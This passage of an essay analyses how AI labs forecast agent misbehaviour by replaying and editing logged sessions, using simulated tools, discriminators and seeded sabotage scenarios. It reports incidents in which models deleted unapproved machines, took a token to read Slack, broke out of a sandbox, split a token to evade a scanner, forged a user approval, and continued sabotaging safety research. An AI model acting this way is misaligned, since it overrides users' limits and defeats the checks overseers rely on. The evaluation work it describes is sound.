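| 10 | 9.31 | 10,737 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 1,153 |
| 40 | 7,523 | 13 |

(Because 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, the last column also gives the number of conversations in which every recorded message still fits, in the earlier example.)

The information disappears because a few logs dominate the average. After 20 replies, a conversation with ten high ratios and ten low ones has a weight of 0.056. One with sixteen high ratios and four low ones has a weight of 41, so it counts as much as about 730 typical conversations. If that user happened to be in a bad mood, their mood will skew the estimate.

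With full text the problem is far worse than in the table, because each reply is a long series of choices. Suppose the two models are so similar that the ratio for each token is either 0.9 or 1.1. The average squared ratio is then only 1.01 per token. Over a single reply of 214 tokens, the median length of a model call in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, it grows to 1.01²¹⁴ ≈ 8.4. After 20 such replies it is about 3 × 10¹⁸, and even 100,000 logs are practically useless for the estimate. If the recorded model would never have written "I couldn't reproduce the error", the logs contain no reactions to that sentence, and no weighting can make up for that.

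Bottou and colleagues drop logs with extreme weights and calculate how much the estimate might be missing as a result. If the remaining weights average 0.3 instead of 1, the logs cover only 30% of what the candidate would do. An estimated failure rate of 2% then means a true rate somewhere between 2% and 72%. This range accounts for the missing 70%, but it is too wide to be much use in deciding whether to release a model.

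A tester could instead calculate the weights from a few broad features of each reply, such as whether it claims success or asks a question. This would make the ratios much less extreme, but the tester would have to assume that nothing else about the reply affects the user, which is doubtful.

### One person's reaction and the average reaction

Reweighting estimates an average over many users. It can't determine what this particular programmer would have typed, and neither can any experiment.

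Suppose a company shows the old model's reply to half its users and the new model's reply to the other half, and 20% of each group object. The share of users who would object to at least one of the two replies could be anywhere from 20%, if the same people would object to both, to 40%, if everyone who dislikes one would have been happy with the other. The experiment can't show where in that range the share falls, because nobody can read both replies as the first answer to their question. Forecasting a misbehaviour rate requires only averages, but finding out whether a new model would have spared a particular person a harmful conversation requires knowing how that person would have responded to it.

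Researchers can come close to working out what the model would have said in a particular conversation. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each event depends on its causes and on a noise term for everything else that affects it. If they know the noise, they can hold it fixed, change a cause, and recalculate what follows.

In a language model, the noise is the random draw that picks each token. The Gumbel-max method, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* for sequences of decisions, writes that draw as

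next token = the token t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t),

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number from a fixed distribution. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Probability of A and B | Value for A | Value for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.31 | −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.70 | A |
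| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.19 | B |

With the same random numbers, the choice changes only if the change in the text has made B more likely relative to A.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, had a small model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed the captain Maeve after the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. When the model used new random numbers to choose its words, the story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original numbers, it stayed the same for a while, until the new name changed one of the word choices. Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve gets her lost sailor back. If nobody stored the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to infer plausible ones from the text.

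Even here the answer depends on which sampler is assumed. Chatzi and colleagues explain that different samplers can match on the probability of every token and still produce different continuations of the changed story. The Gumbel-max rule is one of several reasonable choices.

Keeping the noise can also preserve the token an agent chose but lose the meaning of the choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the token-level noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution, instead of the token.

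None of this applies to the user. A computer can store a sampler's random numbers, but no log contains the programmer's deadline, mood or suspicion that the agent is cutting corners, and nobody knows how to calculate a message from these. The recorded reaction does give some clues. The programmer's demand at turn 32 shows that they read the agent's changes, so they would probably have read a different change too. We can't tell whether they would have accepted a new rounding rule for every invoice.

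A tester could simulate the user with a language model, infer the sampling noise that would have made it write the real message at turn 32, and reuse that noise to generate the user's reaction to the candidate. This would keep the simulated programmer consistent with the recorded one, but the reaction would still depend on how the language model predicts programmers behave.

### Whether one reply is enough

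Stopping after one reply looks sensible, and extra turns brought no meaningful improvement in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. But Williams and colleagues give no figures for these experiments and call their method a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. OpenAI says simulating more turns may become important for realism.

The null result has at least two explanations. Later turns may add little to the rates OpenAI tracks, or they may matter but the simulated users and tools may have introduced about as much error as the extra turns removed. Only the first explanation would justify stopping after one reply.

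The main argument against a one-step test is that it gives the candidate a history it might never have produced. Researchers in imitation learning, in which software learns a task by copying an expert, call the resulting problem compounding error. The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that even if software has a small error rate along the expert's path, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length when it has to continue from its own mistakes.

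Suppose a candidate makes a mistake in 1% of replies when the earlier replies are all good, and one mistake makes every later reply bad. Testing each of 20 turns from a clean history predicts 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 bad replies per conversation. In a real conversation, reply k is bad if any reply up to and including k contains a mistake, which has probability 1 − 0.99^k. Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to 20 gives about 2.0 bad replies, ten times as many.

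Real logs contain the recorded model's mistakes, at the rate it made them, which makes the gap smaller. The forecast goes wrong to the extent that the candidate model makes more, fewer, or different mistakes. Models also sometimes recover from mistakes.

Several experiments have tested whether a bad history makes a model perform worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason before answering were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that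 models could keep a simpler count that went up by one each time, so the difficulty of the step matters too.

Another experiment suggests that a model's score with a clean history can be a poor predictor of its score when the history contains mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles 50 times each, with and without mistakes in their earlier turns. GPT-4.1's success rates on the puzzles with a clean history barely correlated with its success rates with a flawed one (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was much higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

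OpenAI's replays used models that reason before they answer, and the running-total experiment may explain why extra turns made little difference to them. But earlier replies can still make a reasoning model's answers worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer messages from real chats with the original replies still in place, which is effectively a one-step replay. A grader found that earlier replies had contaminated 104 of 729 responses, or about 14%. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply's approach after the user had asked for something else. In one chat, another model carried a setting from one method of plotting data into code for a different method.

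When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length, all 96 retested cases disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text leaves nothing to carry over. The 14% matters more for replay testing, because the logged model introduced some of those faults. If GPT-5.2 had written the whole conversation, it might have avoided them and made others.

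The most direct comparison is between a recorded history and one that the tested model wrote itself. Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested both by removing the assistant's replies and measuring how much response quality fell. Removing recorded replies made responses modestly worse, while removing the model's own replies often made little difference. So who wrote the history seems to matter. But the user messages came from the log in both cases, and they referred to the original replies. The model's own replies may have been less useful because the user wasn't responding to them.

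Li, Li and colleagues took 2,973 conversations with five models, replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model answer the final message again. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. But scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the model presumably needed the code it had already written. Four of the models did better overall without their earlier replies, while DeepSeek V3.2 did worse.

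They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final result. Luck would also produce many improvements, because each conversation got about six attempts and all had started with bad results. So they reran 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edits. Of 219 edits, 57 led to a better result than the unedited rerun, 35 led to a worse one, and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 0.085.

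One earlier reply can therefore change how a conversation ends, but usually doesn't. Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" is also a much more drastic change than replacing it with one from last year's version of the same model, so the effect of a borrowed history in a one-step replay is probably smaller than these numbers. Because the effect can be in either direction, testers can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

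The best evidence on OpenAI's own forecasts is its comparison of GPT-5.4's replies in conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and in conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. Only the second set contained GPT-5.4's earlier replies and users' reactions to them, yet the rates of the measured behaviours differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is reassuring for closely related models, but the average may hide a larger effect in long conversations. If half of the prefixes are only opening messages, a behaviour that doubles in the other half will rise to only 1.5 times its previous rate overall.

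One would most expect forecasts to be wrong for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the model, because people are likely to develop that dependence gradually. OpenAI forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 32.1. This threefold error fits that expectation, but different conversations could account for only a 2.5× error, so some of it must have come from the test environment or from chance. The rest could reflect users growing attached to GPT-5.4 in particular, or more lonely people using ChatGPT that month.

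OpenAI could narrow down the cause by splitting the comparison by turn number, using conversations it already has. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves equally often on both sets of prefixes at turn 2 but at different rates at turn 20, histories and user reactions are the likely cause, and sampling one reply isn't enough to test for that behaviour. If the gap is just as large on opening messages, it must come from what people ask, and simulating more turns won't close it.

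## Rebuilding tools, files and networks for agent replays

A replay that stops after one reply doesn't need a simulated user, but an agent still needs tools to produce that reply, and each tool result affects what it does next. In the terms used for testing self-driving cars, this makes even a single agent reply a closed-loop test, whereas a single chatbot reply is open-loop.

### One different edit

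Suppose turn 31 of the invoice session were longer, and the recorded model also checked its work. The candidate model gives the same commands except at step 3, where it fixes the rounding in tax.py instead of adding a special line for invoice 1047 to print.py.

| Step | Recorded model | Recorded result | Candidate model | Does the recorded result fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run invoice 1047 | Total 118.01 | Same | Yes |
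| 2 | Search the code for "round" | Matches in print.py and tax.py | Same | Yes |
| 3 | Edit print.py | File saved | Edit tax.py | Close enough |
| 4 | Run invoice 1047 | Total 118.00 | Same | Only if the candidate's edit works |
| 5 | Run all tests | 40 passed | Same | Unknown, because tax.py affects every invoice |
| 6 | List the changes | A new line in print.py | Same | No |

At steps 4, 5 and 6, the candidate issues the same commands as the recorded model. A tester who looks up results by command would find a recorded result for each one, but those results came from a program that had been edited differently.

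Step 5 does the most damage because nothing looks wrong. If the candidate's edit breaks three other invoices, the real tests would fail, and the candidate would have to fix the problem, admit the failure or hide it. Instead, the candidate sees the recorded "40 passed" and never faces that choice, and the grader sees an honest report of success. The mistake at step 6 is visible because the candidate finds a line it never wrote. It might delete the line, ask about it or describe it as its own work.

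A tool's output depends on the command and on the state of everything the command reads. A recorded result is safe to reuse only if both are unchanged. Some calls meet this condition even after step 3. For example, if the candidate opens the customer list, the recorded text is still correct because neither model changed that file. But the tests read nearly the whole project, so one edit anywhere can make their recorded output wrong.

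Long replies make it likely that something will differ. Suppose each call has a 95% chance of matching the recorded one as long as all the earlier calls did. The share of replies that match to the end is then

0.95¹¹ ≈ 57% for 11 calls, and 0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 9% for 46 calls.

Those lengths are close to the averages that Zhu et al. and Richards et al. found for coding agents. Williams et al. report that a typical agent session can have hundreds of calls.

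### The risk of using the real tools

Giving the candidate the real tools would solve the matching problem, since every command would return a real result. But the test could then cause the harm it was meant to predict, such as a leak of sensitive data.

OpenAI describes a case from real use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. A user authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. A tester who replayed that request 100 times with live tools to measure how often the model does this could destroy a lot of colleagues' work.

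Even a well-behaved model can do damage in a replay that uses live tools. *Replay a failure and fork it*, the software company ZenML's guide to its replay tool Kitaru, warns that replaying a customer's refund with live tools "refunds the card again". Kitaru still passes calls to live tools by default. In 2026, misconfigured cybersecurity tests let Claude models break into real outside systems, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and OpenAI tightened its controls on testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

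Live tools also don't reproduce the original session very faithfully, because files and web pages change afterward. Frozen results avoid both problems, but in the invoice example they become unreliable at step 3.

### Answering a call that isn't in the log

Testers can supply tool results in several ways without full live access. The table shows what each method would return for three calls that have no valid match in the log.

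| Method | Run the tests after editing tax.py | Look up an order that nobody opened in the log | Email a customer a corrected invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | An outdated result or none | None | None |
| Restored repository | The true result | None | None |
| Read-only connection | None | Today's version of the order | A refusal |
| Simulating model | A guess | A guess | An invented confirmation |
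| Live access | The result for today's code | Today's version of the order | A real confirmation, and the customer gets the email |

Kitaru can return recorded results for matching calls. When a call has no match, the developer can have the replay fail, return an error to the agent, supply a fixed result, or look for a match in a wider set of recordings. ZenML also offers results written by a model.

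Discarding every replay with an unmatched call can bias the misbehaviour rate, because it keeps only the replays whose calls all match the recording. The same selection problem ruled out Yahoo's matching method for conversations. Returning a fixed result for unmatched calls works when the result is predictable, such as "refund accepted", but not when the agent opens a file whose contents can't be predicted.

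Returning an error keeps the replay going, but the candidate model then faces a failure that wouldn't have happened in real use. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so a test with many artificial failures would probably overstate how often a model misbehaves.

ZenML is more relaxed about missing results, calling them "information, not noise". This suits its main purpose of letting a developer investigate a failure or try out a change. If a new prompt makes the agent call a tool it never used before, the developer wants to know. Like Applied Intuition, ZenML recommends an unchanged replay as a control. If the control takes a very different path from the original, ZenML advises against trusting any altered version. Kitaru reruns the whole agent from the beginning, so this control covers early steps as well as late ones.

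Restoring the repository, the project's collection of code, is a better way to handle local commands. The tester loads the version from the time of the session into a container, an isolated environment for running programs. The candidate can then edit any file and run the tests, and the results will reflect its own edits, so nobody has to anticipate what it will do. But the copy has to be complete. If it lacks the agent's work from turns 1 to 30, the candidate will run into errors that the programmer has already seen fixed. A container also can't handle calls that depend on anything outside it, such as a company database.

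A read-only connection lets the candidate look things up in real services during a test without changing them. It works best for information that rarely changes, such as old documentation, and works badly when the candidate writes something and then reads it back. For example, if the candidate opens a support ticket and the tester fakes the confirmation, the candidate won't find the ticket when it looks for it in the real service.

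A model can also do harm just by reading data. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without explicit permission to take the token. A candidate with direct access to the real services, even read-only, could take a real token and read real messages.

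Finally, a language model can simulate the tools' responses. It can respond to any call, but it has to produce failures as well as successes. In the virtual machine case, GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong after failing to find the machines that the user had named. If a simulator had listed all three, the model would probably have deleted the right ones, and the test would have found no problem. The simulator also has to stay consistent, so that a file it described at step 7 has the same contents at step 40.

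### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues combined these methods in their experiment with OpenAI employees' Codex sessions. They chose internal use partly because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company before any public release, and partly because coding agents are especially hard to replay. They started from about 120,000 sessions recorded with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 regenerate the final turn. Another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, so GPT-5.5 never controlled a live system.

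The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- It could see the original ending of the session. If GPT-5.5 gave a command that GPT-5.4 had also given, the simulator could return the recorded result, and it could adapt that result for a similar command. It could also reproduce failures from the original session, such as a lost connection.
- It had the repository from the time of the session in a container, including files not yet under version control. It could run commands there if they needed no network or other outside resource, and return the actual output.
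- It could search a database of tool calls and results from other conversations to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- It had read-only access to network services, which it could use to work out what a call would probably have returned.

In the invoice trace, the simulator could use the recorded results for steps 1 and 2. At step 5 it could ignore the recorded "40 passed" and run the tests on the candidate's version of tax.py. If the candidate then asked an online service for a customer's tax rate, the simulator could look it up. This works only if the simulator detects which recorded results are out of date. At step 5 the recorded "40 passed" is still available to it, and copying that line is easier than running the tests.

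The researchers measured realism with a discriminator, another model based on GPT-5.4. They gave it the shared prefix and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each of the aids they tested appeared to help on its own and to add to the benefit of the others.

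### What a result near 50% proves

When the simulator had no aids, the discriminator, GPT-5.4, identified the simulation in 88.4% of pairs, so it could spot a bad one. The aids therefore removed most of the flaws it could recognise, even in sessions with many tool calls.

But the discriminator could average 50% without guessing on every pair. For example, the simulator might contradict itself in half of the pairs, and the discriminator might notice every time. In the other half, the discriminator might always prefer the simulated ending because the newer model's work looks more competent. This is a plausible worry because the real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the discriminator was comparing two models as well as two sets of tools. Using GPT-5.4 for both endings would make the result easier to interpret.

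The simulator and the discriminator were also based on the same model, so they probably made some of the same mistakes about what real output looks like. An engineer who works on the project every day might immediately notice that a simulated error message names a server the company shut down last year. GPT-5.4 would have no basis for flagging the name unless something in the session contradicted it.

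OpenAI had AI agents rewrite the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator harder to fool. Improving the discriminator as well makes the result more credible than if OpenAI had only improved the simulator. But the simulator's prompts may have become fitted to that particular discriminator, and a new one might be harder to fool.

OpenAI's other reports suggest that this may be so.

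| Source | Discriminator | How often it picked the simulated run as real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

The newer discriminator picked the real run in about 58% of pairs. If it recognised some simulations with certainty and guessed in the remaining pairs, the share q that it recognised would satisfy

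q + (1 − q) / 2 = 0.58,

which gives q = 16%. The same calculation gives 77% for GPT-5.4 when the simulator had no aids. The candidate models and the sessions changed too, so the lower scores don't have to come from a better discriminator. They do make it hard to treat 49.5% as a permanent property of the method.

A simulated session can also look real and still give the wrong forecast. For example, a simulator might grant access that the real server would have denied. Both versions may look equally plausible to a discriminator, but the simulated one wouldn't test whether the candidate respects the denial. Conversely, an odd date in a file listing might reveal the simulation without changing the candidate's behavior.

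### Comparing simulated and real misbehaviour

A more direct check is whether the simulated tools reproduce a known misbehaviour rate. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions with the simulator. This isolates errors in the environment, as in their ChatGPT analysis. For the types of misbehaviour they measured, they found rates similar to those in GPT-5.4's real internal traffic. OpenAI describes the match as "just about, within error bars".

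For serious misbehaviour, error bars can hide a lot. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 120,000 sessions would contain about 12 cases. Using OpenAI's formula for differences due to chance, two such samples could differ by a factor of up to

exp(1.645 × √(1/12 + 1/12)) ≈ 1.96

about 90% of the time, even with a perfect simulator. A simulator that nearly halved the rate of serious misbehaviour could therefore pass. The check is more informative about minor misbehaviour, which is much more common.

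This check is also an easier test than the forecast, because GPT-5.4 is more likely than a new model to repeat the commands in its own logs, which lets the simulator copy more of the recorded results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original ending helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. So a simulator could be accurate for GPT-5.4 but considerably less accurate for GPT-5.5, and the check wouldn't reveal it.

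For the forecast in its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue every prefix, so they faced the same tasks. In real use, employees might give a new model harder work, which would make the comparison unfair. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all the misbehaviour was low severity. Both models had a severity-3 rate of 0.01%, and neither received a severity-4 flag. In its later account of the research, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories.

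OpenAI then grouped the flagged sessions by what the user had wanted and what the model did wrong. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some of the significant increases involved GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, ignoring users' limits on code changes, or acting when the user had only asked a question. These details are arguably more useful than the overall rate because developers can work on a specific behavior before release.

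Some of those flags could in principle come from the simulator. At step 6 of the invoice trace, an outdated result shows the candidate a line it didn't write, and a model that trusts the record might claim the line as its own. Both models used the same kind of simulated tools, so this would explain an increase only if GPT-5.5 received more outdated results than GPT-5.4, which could happen if its commands differed more from the recorded ones. There is no direct evidence that it did, but checking a sample of the flagged sessions for contradictions between tool results would help find out.

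The prefixes for the card came partly from GPT-5.4 sessions and partly from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.5. Including the early version makes the sample more like the use OpenAI was trying to forecast. But employees had to be using that version already, so the forecast came too late to inform the decision to let them start. It could still inform a decision to expand that use.

In its next card, OpenAI didn't compare this internal forecast with what GPT-5.5 later did inside the company. The closest check is the GPT-5.6 Sol forecast, which roughly matched what live monitoring found. This is the best published evidence that tests with simulated tools can predict what an agent does with real ones, because the comparison involves a new model and the kind of misbehaviour that matters most.

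This is only one comparison, though, and OpenAI describes the match only in general terms. Some of the prefixes again came from a pre-final version of the new model. Employees may also have used GPT-5.6 Sol for different or longer tasks than GPT-5.5, a weakness in the live comparison that replay avoids. If harder work caused part of the live increase, the agreement with the simulation would be partly luck.

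OpenAI suspects that some of the increase came from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI employees use widely. It also found that instructions emphasising persistence could strengthen the behaviour. A replay with perfect copies of the files could therefore still underestimate the problem if it ran the model at a lower setting or with different instructions. For the GPT-6 Astra forecast, OpenAI ran each model in the production version of Codex with the system prompt written for that model.

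## Altering recorded sessions to test rarer and more dangerous situations

An agent can't hurt anyone in a replay, however badly it behaves, when its files are copies and its tools are simulated. But it needs an opportunity to misbehave, and few recorded sessions provide one. For instance, an agent can't sabotage a safety project unless someone has assigned it to one and given it enough access to do damage.

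If one session in 10,000 offers an opportunity for sabotage and the candidate model takes it 1% of the time, there is one case of sabotage per million sessions. A random sample of 200,000 sessions would contain 0.2 cases on average, so the chance of finding none is e^(−0.2), or 82%. A tester who adds the opportunity to 1,000 sessions can expect ten cases.

Rates in real use are also low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored during internal use. In one of these responses, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model got past it by quoting an approval the user had never written.

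Old logs also leave out actions that older models never took. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public project it was working on told contributors to open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part. A tester could start a replay where one of them gave up, but the simulated sandbox would need the same weakness, which nobody knew about.

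### Five kinds of edit

A tester can supply the missing situation by editing the log. The table applies the main kinds of perturbation to the invoice session.

| What changes | Example | What may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| A permission | The instructions now let the agent write to the live billing database | An earlier reply in which the agent says it has no access |
| An opportunity | A settings file contains the password for the payment system | Earlier printouts of the same file |
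| A tool result | The test program crashes whenever the agent runs it after turn 31 | Little, because the crash comes after the cut |
| The user's messages | After the fix, the programmer asks the agent to delete the test invoices, and some of them turn out to be real | Little, because the message comes last |
| The model's own conduct | At turn 20, the agent switches off a failing test without mentioning it | Later results that still count all 40 tests |

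The crash tests whether the candidate claims a success it couldn't check, and the edit to turn 20 tests whether it admits something it appears to have done.

Editing a recorded session at a later point leaves less text after the edit that could contradict it. But testers can't use an edit at the end to check whether a model still remembers a rule from turn 5.

### Anthropic's seeded sessions

Anthropic mostly adds to the end of recorded sessions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated audit in which an investigator model sets up situations and tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test. A third model scores the result on several dozen scales, each with a maximum of 10. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, simulate tools, and insert replies as if the tested model had written them. It can also rewind and try something else, so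 one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 2,600 investigations based on about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand.

Some investigations give the model real tools inside a sandboxed copy of Claude Code. The sandbox can hold copies of Anthropic's internal codebases, and the conversation can begin with a real session from the company's own use. The transcript is then almost entirely real, with a few new turns at the end.

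Anthropic chooses some of these seeds because a model acted recklessly or destructively in the original session, and the investigator explores how the session might continue. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios that start from real sessions with a particularly good opportunity to subvert the company or its safety work, whether or not the recorded model did anything wrong. An automated screening process selected these sessions using Anthropic's own list of ways a misaligned model could do harm from inside the company.

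Anthropic found no sign anywhere in the audit that Opus 4.8 pursued dangerous goals of its own. But readers can't tell much about the 23 scenarios from the published scores, which are averages over all the investigations. The 23 make up less than 2% of the scenarios, so even the worst possible score on every one would raise an average by less than 0.2 points.

These scenarios count for more in the next version. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 has 163 of them out of about 1,600, so the same calculation gives about one point. Anthropic says its scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on the mix of scenarios. It scores older models alongside each new one, so comparisons within a card are reasonable, but it would be a mistake to compare Opus 4.8's score in one card with its score in the next.

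By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It acknowledges in its card for Fable 5.1 that the audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents. These gaps matter because adding a few turns to a recorded session is unlikely to elicit behaviour like the hour-long search for a hole in OpenAI's sandbox.

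Anthropic also says that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could measure them well. Editing helps when the *situation* is rare, but if a model shows the behaviour in only one of every 100,000 good opportunities, testing 163 of them will almost certainly not reveal it.

### Whose failures supply the seeds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that starting tests from sessions that went badly favours models that did not produce those sessions. In the audit it describes, the reckless sessions came from Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic expected any bias to slightly favour Sonnet 4.6, which had supplied none. Anthropic didn't think the bias was large, and found that the results changed little depending on which model had supplied the sessions.

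The results of another test in the same card depended more on which model had produced the recorded sessions. Anthropic took internal Claude Code sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had both models produce one next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets of sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set. Both models were destructive less than half the time, even though every original session had gone wrong at that point, so some of the original failures were evidently due to chance.

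This possible bias makes one of the main results for Opus 4.8 harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 takes far fewer reckless actions than the previous two Opus models, but also says that reckless tool use is the score the seeds are most likely to distort. Because Opus 4.8 was the newest model, there had been the least time to collect seeds from its sessions.

Evidence from outside the audit suggests that the improvement is real, although its size is less certain. In a test with computer tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, Opus 4.8 was less likely than any earlier Claude model to fake a solution. Monitoring of internal use also found that Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, except for limits on network requests.

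### Tests built from incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI also turns real failures into tests. During internal use, its long-running model caused several incidents that the existing evaluations had not predicted. In one, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces, and reassembled them while the program was running, so that the complete token never appeared in one place.

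OpenAI paused access to the model and used such failures to develop adversarial evaluations. It concluded that these evaluations should be as long as real sessions, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. For this reason, it would be hard to detect the split token with a one-action test like Anthropic's.

OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations made its behaviour safer in real use. This is encouraging for a test built from incidents, because a model could instead learn to avoid only the exact failures in the test. But OpenAI gives no figures and changed its monitoring and training in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the evaluations predicted.

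Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards that included a monitor able to follow the whole session and pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before it ran, which may have contributed to its low severity rating.

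OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model doesn't always repeat the misaligned action in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an incident may therefore mean only that the model behaved better that time. The relevant measure is the share of bad actions that the monitor caught.

### Histories in which the sabotage has begun

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs continuation tests in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. When a test starts, the model's own history already contains invented reasoning and actions that begin an attempt to compromise safety research. The institute measures how often the model actively continues the attempt. Anthropic's seeded sessions, by contrast, add a few turns to real work.

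Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards. The card for Mythos Preview doesn't name the outside tester, but the institute later reported the same 7% figure for that model.

| Model | Continued the attempt, first results | Continued the attempt, July 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 12% | |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | 1.7% |
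| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | | 0.1% |

Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 1.7% between the two columns. For the second column, the institute reran its tests on the released versions of the older models and used a very high reasoning setting and new methods for making the scenarios realistic. Any of these changes could explain the fall. Mythos Preview carried on seven times as often as Opus 4.8 in the first column and about twice as often in the second, so even the ratio between two models depends on how the institute runs the test.

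The 0.1% for Opus 5 is 2 cases in 1,482 runs. The institute warns that these runs cover only a limited number of scenarios. Hundreds of runs of the same few situations show that Opus 5 reliably stops in those situations, but they provide much less evidence about sabotage it might encounter elsewhere.

Models also differ in how openly they continue an attempt. In the first results, Mythos Preview's output did not match its reasoning in 65% of the cases where it continued, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers took this mismatch as a sign of covert behaviour.

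In all of these cases, the models were continuing sabotage that had already begun in the history they were given. The institute also gave models similar research work with no misconduct in the history, and Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never sabotaged it.

### What a rate from an edited session means

The 7% for Mythos Preview doesn't predict the share of research projects it will sabotage, because that also depends on how often such situations arise, which an edited log can't show. A screening process like Anthropic's could provide an estimate of that frequency as a by-product. If it found 163 good opportunities in two million sessions (the two million is invented), such opportunities would arise about once in 12,000 sessions. Multiplying that frequency by the misbehaviour rate in the test would give a rough forecast, but only if the test leaves the opportunities as they were, because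 the count of real opportunities doesn't apply to ones an investigator has made more tempting.

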